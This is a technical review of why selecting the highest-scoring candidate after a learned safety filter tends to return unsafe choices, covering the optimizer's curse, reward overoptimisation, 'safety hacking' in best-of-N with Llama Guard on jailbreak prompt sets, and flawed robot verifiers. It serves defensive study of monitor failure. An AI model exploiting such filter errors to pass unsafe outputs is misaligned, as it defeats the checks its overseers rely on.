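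Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best scorer if it beat the current version. They also scored versions on 600 separate questions that the system never used for selection. When the system used 16 questions for selection, the best rewrite's real advantage over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. At the end of the main study's runs, the final version's score on those 16 questions was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the separate questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

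A choice can still be safe, and even right, when its utility score is inflated. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the winner's overstatement from the chooser's regret. For example, one option might have an estimate of 10 and a true value of 7, and another an estimate of 9 and a true value of 8. The chooser picks the first, so the overstatement is 3 but the regret is 1. When all candidates are equally good, the regret is zero however large the overstatement.

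Luck can cause a violation only by inflating the safety score, and a filter selects for inflated scores. A candidate whose true safety is one standard deviation of error below the threshold passes about 16% of the time. When it does pass, its score overstates its safety by about 1.53 standard deviations on average, as Hu and Tang calculate for the equivalent case of a harmful change that gets accepted. In a pool of 100 candidates that all lie two standard deviations below the threshold, each has only a 2.3% chance of passing, but at least one passes about 90% of the time if their errors are independent. The selector then returns an infeasible candidate when it should have abstained.

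Ranking by utility makes this worse if the utility and safety scores share errors, as they may when one model produces both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and 100 candidates are equally useful, the candidate with the highest utility score has a safety score that is about 1.25 standard deviations too high on average, even before filtering.

### Small average errors can still mislead

These examples treat errors as random noise, which better measurement would reduce. But a model can also make systematic errors, even when its average error is low.

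*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this with a treatment whose intensity can vary from 0 to 1. The benefit rises steadily to a peak at an intensity of 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. An analyst with unlimited, noise-free data fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits very well, with a root-mean-square error of about 6% of the peak benefit. But it keeps rising, so the analyst chooses an intensity of 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the peak and the true benefit is zero.

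The average error is small because the line is badly wrong only in a narrow region, but the analyst chooses from that region. More data of the same kind would produce the same line. A safety model can fail in the same way if it is accurate for ordinary candidates but wrong about a few unusual ones that score highly on utility.

Bastani and colleagues also tested a more realistic case, a simulated programme that assigns refugees to cities. They built the simulation so that no assignment could achieve higher expected employment than random assignment. A standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit, still produced estimated gains of around 60%.

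### Utility that goes with danger

The top of a ranking can be unsafe even when the utility scores contain no error. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, and the filter passes 10 of them along with all 900 safe ones, it classifies 99% of the candidates correctly. But if five of those 10 unsafe candidates have a utility above 0.9, and only five of the 900 safe ones do, then half of the top 10 candidates that pass are unsafe.

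| Group | Safe | Unsafe | Feasible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Accepted by the filter | 900 | 10 | 98.9% |
| Accepted, with utility above 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

A selector that returns the ten best accepted candidates therefore has a feasibility rate of 50%. If it returns only the best one, and safe and unsafe candidates are equally likely to rank first, that candidate is unsafe half the time.

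Among accepted candidates, the odds of being unsafe are 10 to 900, or 1 to 90. An accepted unsafe candidate has a 50% chance of scoring above 0.9, which is 90 times the 0.56% chance for an accepted safe one. About half of the accepted candidates that score above 0.9 are therefore unsafe. A weaker link between utility and danger would still raise the unsafe share. If unsafe candidates were only ten times as likely as safe ones to score above 0.9, about 10% of the top group would be unsafe, compared with 1.1% of the accepted pool.

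The filter still helps in this example. If half of the 100 unsafe candidates score above 0.9, then without the filter 50 of the 55 candidates above that level (91%) would be unsafe. The filter removes nine-tenths of the unsafe candidates, but those that remain are concentrated among the high scorers, from which the selector chooses.

Utility and danger rise together when the same property produces both. In the secukinumab trial, the highest dose had both the highest response rate and the highest rate of infections. A more specific answer to a question about explosives may be both more useful to the person asking and more dangerous. In other cases, the less useful candidates can be the more dangerous ones. A clumsy robot movement may fail at the task and knock something over, in which case ranking by utility improves safety.

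### Choices at the boundary

A safety constraint *binds* when it excludes a better candidate, so that the best feasible candidate lies at the threshold. The selector then selects for candidates that only just pass, and even a small error can change whether such a candidate passes.

Suppose that a drug's benefit and harm both rise with the dose, and that the limit on harm is 25% of patients. A study estimates the harm at every dose. Its error shifts the whole curve up or down by the same amount and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The chooser takes the highest dose whose estimated harm is within the limit, so the estimate for that dose is exactly 25%. The true rate is above 25% if the study underestimated harm, which happens half the time. It is above 28% about 16% of the time.

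Lam and Qian (2019) argue in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* that when the true optimum lies on the constraint boundary and the chooser replaces the true constraint with a sample average, the solution will probably lie on the estimated boundary and have a significant probability of being infeasible. They conclude that the chooser needs a safety margin to have any reasonable confidence that the solution is feasible.

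A larger study makes the violations smaller but not rarer. If the standard deviation falls from 3 points to 0.3, the chosen dose still exceeds the limit half the time, but the average excess in those cases falls from about 2.4 points to 0.24. Estimates of the objective behave similarly. According to *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the probability that the optimised estimate is too optimistic does not approach zero as the sample grows.

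The figure of one half depends on several assumptions:

- The constraint binds, and the chooser knows that a higher dose is more useful.
- There are enough doses near the limit for the chosen estimate to fall almost exactly on it.
- The error is as likely to be positive as negative.
- The error is the same for every dose, so the chooser cannot favour a dose with a lucky error.

If a separate study tests each dose, the last assumption fails and violations become more common. With doses at every whole percentage point of true harm and independent errors of 3 points, the chosen dose breaks the limit about 67% of the time, because only one of the doses above the limit has to pass by luck. With only a few widely spaced doses, the chosen one may be well below the estimated limit, so a violation is less likely.

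The problem disappears if the constraint is slack. Suppose the benefit peaks at a dose with a true harm of 15% and then declines. With the shared error, the chooser takes that dose unless the study overestimates harm by more than 10 points, in which case the chooser picks a lower, safer dose.

### Accuracy over the pool and accuracy at the top

A filter's average accuracy does not predict the feasibility rate of what the selector returns. In the 1,000-candidate pool, the filter classifies about 99% of candidates correctly, but half of the top ten are unsafe. The drug study gives a similar result if its doses are spread evenly over true harm from 0% to 100% and are close enough together that one always lies almost exactly at the estimated limit. The shared 3-point error then misclassifies only about 2.4% of the doses on average, because most are far from the limit. The filter is about 98%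 accurate, but the selected dose is infeasible half the time. To measure the feasibility rate, developers have to run the whole selector and test what it returns.

Accurate safety scores remove the problem whatever its cause, because no unsafe candidate can be selected if the filter accepts none. The scores only have to be accurate for candidates that could rank at the top. If they aren't, the feasibility of the top candidates depends largely on how utility relates to safety. If the two rise together, the top candidates can be safer than the accepted pool. In the 1,000-candidate example, if ten safe candidates and none of the ten accepted unsafe ones had utility scores above 0.9, the top ten would be 100% feasible. If utility scores were unrelated to safety and to errors in the safety scores, the top ten would be 98.9% feasible on average, the same as the accepted pool.

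### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a high estimate with some scepticism. The chooser combines it with a prior, which is a belief about how true values are distributed before seeing the scores. With normal distributions and independent errors, this *shrinks* each estimate toward the prior mean m:

adjusted estimate = m + w (estimate − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²).

If true safety averages 0.50 in a pool and s equals e, then w is one half. A candidate with an estimated safety of 0.78 gets an adjusted estimate of 0.64, which is below a threshold of 0.70.

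If the prior is right, the adjusted estimate is the candidate's expected true value given all the scores. Choosing the candidate with the highest adjusted estimate uses no information beyond those scores and the prior, so it introduces no further bias. But, as Ben-Haim points out, it is hard to know where the prior should come from.

Shrinking utility scores often leaves the winner unchanged. If all the estimates are equally noisy, they move toward the mean in proportion and keep their order. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others each hold 45 coins, but their labels are very noisy, and the highest reads 60. Someone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

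Even after shrinkage, a candidate whose adjusted safety is exactly at the threshold has about an even chance of being infeasible. If higher-utility candidates tend to be more dangerous, shrinking toward the average of the whole pool could also make a dangerous high scorer look safer, because the average candidate in the 1,000-candidate pool is safe. Shrinkage should instead use the average of candidates with similar utility.

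In Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement across 151 runs with 16 test questions. But in individual settings, the average reported gain was still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points, because the candidates shared errors that shrinkage cannot detect. Hu and Tang also tried an acceptance rule that used a prior from a pilot study. Over whole runs, it ended 2.1 points below simply keeping whatever scored better, a difference that could be due to chance.

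### Testing the winner again

A fresh test of the winner does not need a prior. The error in the first score was lucky because it helped the candidate win, but the second score played no part in the selection. For the winner among 100 equal candidates, the first estimate is 2.5 standard deviations too high on average, while an unbiased second estimate is correct on average.

Hu and Tang rescored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions, which took about a tenth as much computation as evaluating the candidates in a 16-question run. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error was as large as a typical gain, so a single retest could not reliably show whether an instruction had improved.

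The second test improves safety only if it catches unsafe candidates that the first one missed. Suppose the top ten in the 1,000-candidate example go through another test that passes every safe candidate and 10% of unsafe ones, independently of the first. It passes the five safe candidates and an average of 0.5 unsafe ones, which raises the feasible share to about 91%. If it passes the same unsafe candidates as the first test, the share stays at 50%.

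Bastani and colleagues show that fresh data alone may not provide this independence, because a second model trained on a separate split of the data can be wrong in the same way as the first. They recommend evaluating decisions with outcomes recorded in a randomised trial instead of a model's predictions. They found 55 papers from ten years of *Management Science* that reported a benefit from data-driven decisions. Of these, 53 used a model's predictions to estimate the benefit, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

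Retesting also loses its value if the chooser keeps retesting candidates until one passes. Suppose the ten top-ranked candidates all miss the threshold by one standard deviation of the retest's error. Each has a 16% chance of passing, so a chooser who works down the list has about an 82% chance of finding one that passes. That candidate will have benefited from luck in the retest as well as in the original ranking.

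Setting data aside for a second test leaves less for the original choice. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) proposes calculating the bias and subtracting it, which uses all the data but requires knowing the cost function and the decision rule. Corrections can also make an estimate noisier. Berman and colleagues compared several corrections in simulated experiments and found that none was best in every case. When the options differed greatly, the uncorrected estimate did best, because the right option usually won and luck had little effect on the choice.

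## What happens when a safety filter is followed by reward maximisation

Even in a fixed pool, high-scoring candidates can violate the safety threshold more often than others. Developers often enlarge the pool in the hope of finding a better candidate. Experiments with constrained best-of-N have found that a larger N can make unsafe choices either more or less common.

### Constrained best-of-N step by step

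Constrained best-of-N draws N candidates independently from one source, discards those that fail the safety filter, and returns the remaining candidate with the highest estimated utility. If none remain, it abstains.

Suppose that on each draw the filter rejects the candidate 60% of the time, accepts a safe one 39% of the time and an unsafe one 1%. With N = 1, the selector abstains on 60% of tasks, and 2.5% of the candidates it returns are unsafe (0.01 / 0.40).

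With N = 100, the selector almost never abstains, but 63% of the time at least one unsafe candidate passes the filter, along with about 39 safe ones. Whether the selector then returns an unsafe candidate depends on the utility scores. If those scores were unrelated to safety, 2.5% of the returned candidates would still be unsafe.

### Reward overoptimisation

Selecting harder for a proxy score can lower true utility even when safety plays no part. This is called *reward overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), using a fixed reward model in place of human judgement. As they selected harder for an imperfect copy of that model, the fixed model's score first rose and then fell.

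Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, examine how this limit depends on the data used to train the proxy. Developers train a reward model on comparisons, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. Aouad and colleagues quantify the strength of selection with the KL divergence K, a standard measure of how far the returned answers shift from the source's unselected answers. For best-of-N they use K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 4.5 at N = 256 and 8.0 at N = 8,192.

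If true utilities are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain over an unselected answer is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 600 comparisons and p = 0.1, the second term is 4.8. K reaches that value at about N = 330, and beyond this point a larger N no longer raises the ceiling.

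The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth. Much smaller reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gain each small model could reach grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of training comparisons, so increasing the data 500-fold multiplies that term by only about 1.4.

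For the smallest reward model, the results fit ln M almost equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues also found the best N using the true rewards, which a developer normally cannot see. Their pipeline has no safety filter, so the results cover the loss of utility but not the share of unsafe choices.

### Safety hacking

Wachi and colleagues study what happens when candidates are filtered before they are ranked. They use the term *safety hacking* for any false acceptance, meaning that the selector returns a candidate that passes the learned filter but violates the true safety criterion. The term does not imply intent, and abstentions do not count as safety hacking.

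They divide the problem into *contamination*, the unsafe share of the accepted candidates, and *amplification*, any further increase the ranking causes. In the example above, contamination is 2.5%. If the ranking raised the unsafe share of returned candidates to 10%, the other 7.5 percentage points would be amplification.

Their bounds on the probability of an unsafe choice come from a simple argument. Pick any utility score as a dividing line. Let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, accepted and above the line, and let b be the chance that it is unsafe, accepted and above the line. If at least one of the N draws is an unsafe candidate above the line and none is a safe one above it, an unsafe candidate must win. Therefore

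P(unsafe choice) ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N.

By the same reasoning, a safe candidate must win if at least one safe candidate is above the line and no unsafe one is, so

P(unsafe choice) ≤ 1 − [(1 − b)^N − (1 − a − b)^N].

The line can go wherever it gives the tightest bound. Suppose that no safe candidate scores above some level, but 1% of draws are unsafe, accepted and above it. With the line at that level, a = 0 and b = 0.01, so the lower bound is 1 − 0.99^N. At least 63% of choices are unsafe at N = 100, and at least 99% at N = 500. If safe candidates instead far outnumber unsafe ones above the line, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.001, the upper bound at N = 100 is about 10%.

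Neither formula contains the filter's overall accuracy. Wachi and colleagues use an example with only two possible answers to show how little accuracy can help. The source gives the safe answer 99.9% of the time and the unsafe one 0.1%. The unsafe answer's safety score is exactly at the cut-off, so it passes, and its utility score is slightly higher than the safe answer's.

With a cut-off of 0.95, the safety score's root-mean-square error is only 0.03, because the score is wrong on one draw in a thousand. But the selector returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears in the pool, which happens 95% of the time with 3,000 draws. If the unsafe answer were rarer, proportionally more draws would give the same result.

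More generally, suppose the line can rise with N so that the expected number of safe candidates above it approaches zero while the expected number of unsafe ones keeps growing. Then the probability of an unsafe choice approaches 1. This need not hold for every prompt, but if it holds for 5% of them, the overall rate of unsafe choices eventually reaches at least about 5%.

### A simulation with three kinds of candidate

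To illustrate this, Wachi and colleagues ran a simulation with the proportions used above: 39% of candidates are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe but accepted, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Safe candidates have a true utility of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The utility score adds a normally distributed error that varies much more for unsafe candidates (standard deviation 1.0) than for safe ones (0.2).

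The table, calculated from those numbers, shows how many accepted candidates score above various thresholds in 100,000 draws. The last column gives the N at which the pool contains an average of one such candidate.

| Utility score | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe share | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 39,000 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Above 0.8 | 19,500 | 274 | 1.4% | 5 |
| Above 1.0 | 6,188 | 212 | 3.3% | 16 |
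| Above 1.2 | 887 | 159 | 15% | 96 |
| Above 1.4 | 53 | 115 | 69% | 600 |
| Above 1.6 | 1 | 81 | 98% | 1,200 |

As N grows, the winning score rises, so the selected candidate comes from further down the table. The chance of an unsafe choice first falls, to about 2% at N = 4, because unsafe candidates are less common among moderately high scores than in the accepted pool as a whole. It then rises because almost all the very high scores belong to unsafe candidates.

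In the simulation, as N increased from 1 to 8,192, the unsafe share of returned candidates rose from 0.023 to 0.9996 and mean true utility fell from 0.786 to 0.200. A developer who tested this selector only up to N = 8 would have seen no warning.

Wachi and colleagues also changed one factor at a time. When they gave safe and unsafe candidates the same error of 0.2, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32. When they removed the unsafe accepted candidates, the share was zero at every N. With an error of 0.6 for unsafe candidates, the unsafe share reached 0.697 at N = 8,192. When the selector picked an accepted candidate at random, the share stayed near its starting value. A large N therefore causes harm here only if the filter accepts some unsafe candidates and those candidates get most of the highest scores.

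### The language-model test

The simulation's scores are unfavourable by design, so Wachi and colleagues also tested real models. They used 714 prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three collections of harmful requests, and set aside another 179 for calibration. They drew 256 answers to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and used Llama Guard as the filter and the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

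The outcome depended on the reward model. The share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256 with Beaver, but fell to 6.8% with Skywork. The answers, filter decisions and safety labels were identical, so only the ranking can explain the difference.

An unsafe answer can win either because the filter accepted only unsafe answers, or because it accepted both kinds and the best unsafe answer outranked the best safe one. Only the first case is possible when N = 1. The table includes a further test in which Wachi and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma, another open safety model. All rates are shares of the prompts that the selector answered, and the rates for the two cases may not add up exactly to the total because of rounding.

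| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | No safe answer available, N = 256 | Unsafe outranks safe, N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

Drawing more answers almost eliminated cases with no safe answer available. With Beaver, however, unsafe answers outranked safe ones often enough to more than cancel that benefit. In the ShieldGemma test at N = 256, the filter accepted both safe and unsafe answers on about 39% of answered prompts, and an unsafe answer ranked highest on 35% of those.

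In the ShieldGemma test, the unsafe rate per answered prompt also understates the rise in unsafe answers, because the selector abstained on 14.2% of prompts at N = 1 but only 1.3% at N = 256. Multiplying each rate by the share of prompts answered gives unsafe answers on roughly 10% of all prompts at N = 1 and 15% at N = 256.

Beaver's training may explain its ranking. The model comes from the Safe RLHF project, which trains separate models for helpfulness and harm. A helpfulness score that leaves out harm could easily rank a detailed answer to a dangerous request above a refusal. Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that unsafe answers were more likely than safe ones to get very high scores from Beaver, while the reverse was true for Skywork.

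Errors by the HarmBench classifier could also explain part of the rise. If it wrongly flags detailed answers and Beaver scores such answers highly, the measured rate of unsafe choices would rise with N even if the true rate did not. Ratings from a second judge, GPT-5 mini, give some evidence against this explanation. It rated the chosen answers on a scale that gives zero to unsafe or useless ones. When Beaver was used to choose the answers, GPT-5 mini's ratings fell as N grew, while Beaver's own scores rose. All the prompts were adversarial, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary use.

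### Softening the choice

Always taking the top scorer makes the selector vulnerable to a few extreme scores. Wachi and colleagues propose *constrained pessimistic sampling*, which picks at random among the accepted candidates but favours those with higher scores. It first clips the scores to a fixed range. A candidate with clipped score r then gets the weight

max(0, (r − λ)/β).

The developer sets β, and the algorithm finds the λ that makes the weights average 1. Each candidate's probability is its weight divided by the number of accepted candidates.

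Suppose three accepted candidates score 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, λ is also 1, the weights are 0, 1 and 2, and the selection probabilities are 0%, 33% and 67%. With β = 4, the probabilities are 25%, 33% and 42%. With β = 0.1, the top-scoring candidate is always selected, as in ordinary best-of-N.

No weight can exceed 1 + w/β, where w is the width of the score range. In the simulation, w was 4 and β was 1, so no candidate could be more than five times as likely to win as under a random choice. In a pool with 1,000 accepted candidates, the top scorer would have at most a 0.5% chance of winning. Since unsafe candidates make up 2.5% of the accepted pool on average, their total chance of winning cannot exceed 12.5%, however large N is.

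Wachi and colleagues prove a more general bound that also does not depend on N. Let κ be the contamination and C the average squared weight, which is 1 for a random choice and larger for a more concentrated one. The unsafe share of choices differs from κ by at most √((C − 1)κ(1 − κ)). In the simulation, this gives a looser ceiling of about 34%.

The measured share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. With β = 0.02, which is close to always taking the top scorer, the share was 15.2% at N = 8,192. The simulation cannot show how much softening the choice reduces utility, because all its safe candidates are equally useful. In practice, a very soft choice would often pass over the best safe candidate.

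Softening can also increase the share of unsafe choices. With Skywork at N = 256, the share was 8.7% under the softened rule and 6.8% under plain ranking. Skywork's highest scores tended to go to safe answers, and the softened rule gave up part of that advantage. Softening limits both the damage from a bad ranking and the benefit of a good one, and it cannot remove unsafe candidates that the filter has already accepted.

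### A robot with a flawed simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with a simulated robot. It used LIBERO-Safety, a test suite in which a robot arm moves household objects while avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. The suite has 60 cases (20 instructions at three levels of difficulty), and the robot attempted each case ten times.

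At each decision, a policy called π0.5 proposed N short movement sequences, with N between 1 and 75. A verifier predicted the next five control steps of each sequence in a copy of the simulator and scored the sequence for safety and task progress. The robot carried out the sequence with the best average of the two scores. The main experiments did not filter out unsafe sequences first, so the robot could still choose a sequence with a predicted safety violation if it made enough progress.

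Khattar and colleagues then introduced errors into the verifier while leaving the robot's actual environment unchanged. One version added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction to the predicted positions of objects. In another, the predicted arm responded too weakly to commands, and in the third it responded too strongly. Because the researchers knew the errors, they could rescore each chosen movement with the accurate simulator.

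| Verifier | N | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Average of the three flawed verifiers | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

The larger N helped slightly on average, even with a flawed verifier, although chance could account for much of the difference. The accurate verifier cut violations by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the flawed verifiers. Almost all of its gain in safe completions came by N = 5.

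Some cases became much worse as N grew. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly in the verifier, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The pattern remained when Khattar and colleagues increased the attempts per case to 18. On a banana-placing task, with an arm that responded too weakly, violations rose from four attempts in ten at N = 5 to eight in ten at N = 50. But they chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples show that reversals can happen but don't show how often they do.

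**Predicted and missed violations.** An unsafe movement can be selected for two reasons. In what Khattar and colleagues call an *accepted unsafe choice*, the verifier predicts the violation, but the movement's progress score outweighs it, which can happen even with a perfect verifier. ("Accepted" does not mean the movement passed a safety filter.) In a *missed unsafe choice*, the verifier predicts no violation, but one occurs. This is a false acceptance and corresponds to safety hacking.

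To isolate the missed violations, they tried *safety-first selection*, a constrained best-of-N method that discards every movement with a predicted violation and picks the remaining one with the most progress. They applied it to saved decisions from the noisy-position runs, using the 40 cases at the two easier levels. Decisions with a missed violation rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. These were a small minority, since the 400 attempts could contain up to 16,000 decisions.

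Some of the 66 additional missed violations may come from the change in which decisions were counted, rather than from worse choices among accepted movements. At N = 5, the filter rejected every movement at 268 decisions, and Khattar and colleagues left those decisions out of the count. By N = 75, the filter had accepted at least one movement at every decision, so all 268 were counted. A selector with N = 5 would have abstained at those 268 decisions, but Khattar and colleagues did not test whether stopping there would have been safe.

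Missed violations also rose with the other two errors, from 17 to 50 when the predicted arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. These counts come from the original rule, which averages safety and progress. Safety-first selection would have made the same choices at those decisions, because a movement with no predicted violation that wins on the average must also have the most progress among the movements with no predicted violation.

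### Soft selection and new weights for the robot

Khattar and colleagues tested a different soft rule at N = 75. It chooses each movement with probability proportional to exp(βR/σ), where R is the movement's combined score and σ is a fixed value for the typical spread of scores. A larger β makes this rule favour high-scoring movements more strongly, which is the opposite of its effect in Wachi and colleagues' rule.

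| Error in the verifier | Best β | Safe completion, top scorer → soft rule | Violations, top scorer → soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |

The direction is encouraging, but Khattar and colleagues tried four values of β on the same cases, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates the best results. If all attempts were independent, the largest gain in safe completion, 4.3 points, would have a standard error of about 2.9 points. The best β also depended on which error the verifier had, which a developer would not usually know. At β = 0.5, the choice was so close to random that most of the benefit disappeared.

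They also tried recalibration, which changes the weights on the safety and progress scores. For each kind of error, they fitted one pair of weights to saved decisions rescored with the accurate simulator. On the hardest tasks with human hands, this removed the decline described above, and safe completion rose from 80% at N = 30 to 86% at N = 75.

Results were mixed across the test cases. For the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% and violations fell from 5.4% to 4.4%. For the arm that responded too weakly, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8% and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. Both comparisons used soft selection and excluded the three cases used for fitting, which may have been too few to represent the other 57.

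With noisy positions, the fitting procedure gave the safety score a weight of zero. It chose weights to maximise the average of safety and progress, and the noisy safety predictions evidently did not help raise that average. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. Fitting weights to a combined score can therefore remove a noisy safety check altogether.

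### Better results with more candidates

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering and ranking can improve both safety and utility. Its method, FOCAL, trains a controller only from recorded data. At each step, the controller generates N actions, keeps those that a learned hazard model predicts will not lead to a violation, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If no action passes the filter, it takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard instead of abstaining.

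The experiments used different values of N on five tasks. Two of these, Hopper and Walker2d, reward a simulated walking robot for moving forward but impose a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Return is scaled so that 0 is the worst result in the recorded data and 1 is the best. The maximum average cost allowed per episode is 1.

| N | Hopper return | Hopper cost | Walker2d return | Walker2d cost |
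|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

On Hopper, going from 1 to 16 candidates raised the return by two-thirds and reduced the cost to zero. On Walker2d, more candidates lowered the cost but also slightly lowered the return. On the other three tasks, the cost was zero for every number of candidates tested.

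The hazard model made substantial errors. On three tasks in a separate test, FOCAL's action had passed the hazard check at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. These errors may not have grown into a larger problem because Keswani and colleagues train the generator to stay close to recorded actions, where the learned scores are likely to be more reliable. They also reduce the random variation between candidates when the hazard model predicts danger nearby.

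They tested the second measure on a driving task, CarGoal1, keeping N at 16 and the filter unchanged. With three fixed amounts of variation, the cost was between 1.36 and 1.63, above the limit. When the amount depended on the predicted danger, the cost was 0.80.

On all five tasks, return was lower with 64 candidates, the largest N, than with 16. This may be the start of overoptimisation, but the drops were only 0.02 to 0.06, so they could also be due to chance.

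### What decides the direction

A larger N raises the winning utility score on average, so its effect on safety depends on how the unsafe share of accepted candidates changes as the score rises. If unsafe candidates are more common at higher scores, as with Beaver, unsafe choices become more common as N grows. The reverse happens with Skywork. The filter's error rate alone does not determine the effect, since it was the same for both reward models.

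More draws also help by making it more likely that the pool contains a safe candidate. This benefit is greatest at small N and fades once almost every pool contains one. This is one reason a selector can improve between N = 1 and N = 5 and then get worse.

A developer can measure the direction by generating one large pool of answers for each task, running the selector on random subsets of different sizes, and having a separate judge label the selected answers. Wachi and colleagues did this by shuffling each prompt's 256 answers 100 times, which gave them results for every smaller N without generating more text. The results cannot be extrapolated beyond the size of the pool, because the direction can reverse as N grows, as it did after N = 4 in the simulation.

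These measurements also assume independent draws. Some search methods use the scores of early candidates to guide how they generate later ones. Wachi and colleagues suggest that this could amplify the filter's errors more strongly, but they did not test it.

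## Penalties, safety margins and cautious predictions

A selector that removes candidates below the safety threshold and then picks the one with the highest utility score treats its safety and utility estimates as exact. Developers can make it more cautious by subtracting predicted harm from the utility score, by requiring safety estimates to clear the threshold by a margin, or by training the scoring model to predict low values for unfamiliar candidates. Each method has a setting that controls how cautious it is, but can still return unsafe candidates.

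### Penalties

A penalty combines estimated utility û and predicted harm ĥ into one score,

û(x) − λĥ(x),

and the selector returns the candidate with the highest score. The weight λ is the amount of utility the selector will give up to avoid one unit of predicted harm. At λ = 0 it ignores harm. For a fixed set of candidates, raising λ can only lower the average predicted harm of the choices or leave it unchanged.

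This makes it easy to find the weight that meets a limit on average harm:

1. Draw several candidates for each of a set of calibration tasks, and score them all for utility and harm.
2. Try a value of λ, and calculate the average predicted harm of the winners.
3. If the average is above the limit, try a higher λ, and if it is below, try a lower one. Halve the search interval each time.

Ten halvings narrow an interval from 0 to 2 down to a width of 0.002.

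Chittepu and colleagues use a search of this kind in their method, LARA. For each trial weight λ, they average the predicted harm over all the sampled answers, counting each answer in proportion to exp((r − λc)/β), where r is the reward, c is the predicted harm and β controls how strongly a high score counts. They then use the λ that meets the limit in ordinary best-of-N. This calibration is only approximate for best-of-N, although Chittepu and colleagues treat it as exact. Best-of-N always takes the top scorer, and how strongly it selects depends on N instead of β. A developer should therefore also check the average harm of the answers that best-of-N returns.

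Chittepu and colleagues calibrated the penalty weight for two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The models exceeded the limit on average predicted harm when the weight was lower than the calibrated one, and when it was higher they met the limit but gave answers that were less helpful than they needed to be.

They also prove that the estimated weight approaches the ideal one as the numbers of calibration prompts and answers grow. The theorem is little help in choosing those numbers, because its conditions require at least 6.7 billion answers per prompt when reward and harm both lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers weights up to 2.

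The benefit of LARA also depends on the judge. For the Llama model, the calibrated weight was 0.6, and Chittepu and colleagues compared it with weights of 0 and 2.0 on 1,024 test prompts. According to the Beaver reward and cost models, the answers were very harmful at 0, and raising the weight from 0.6 to 2.0 made them less helpful and only slightly less harmful. But GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same ratings at all three weights. According to both judges, Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, had the best balance of helpfulness and harm.

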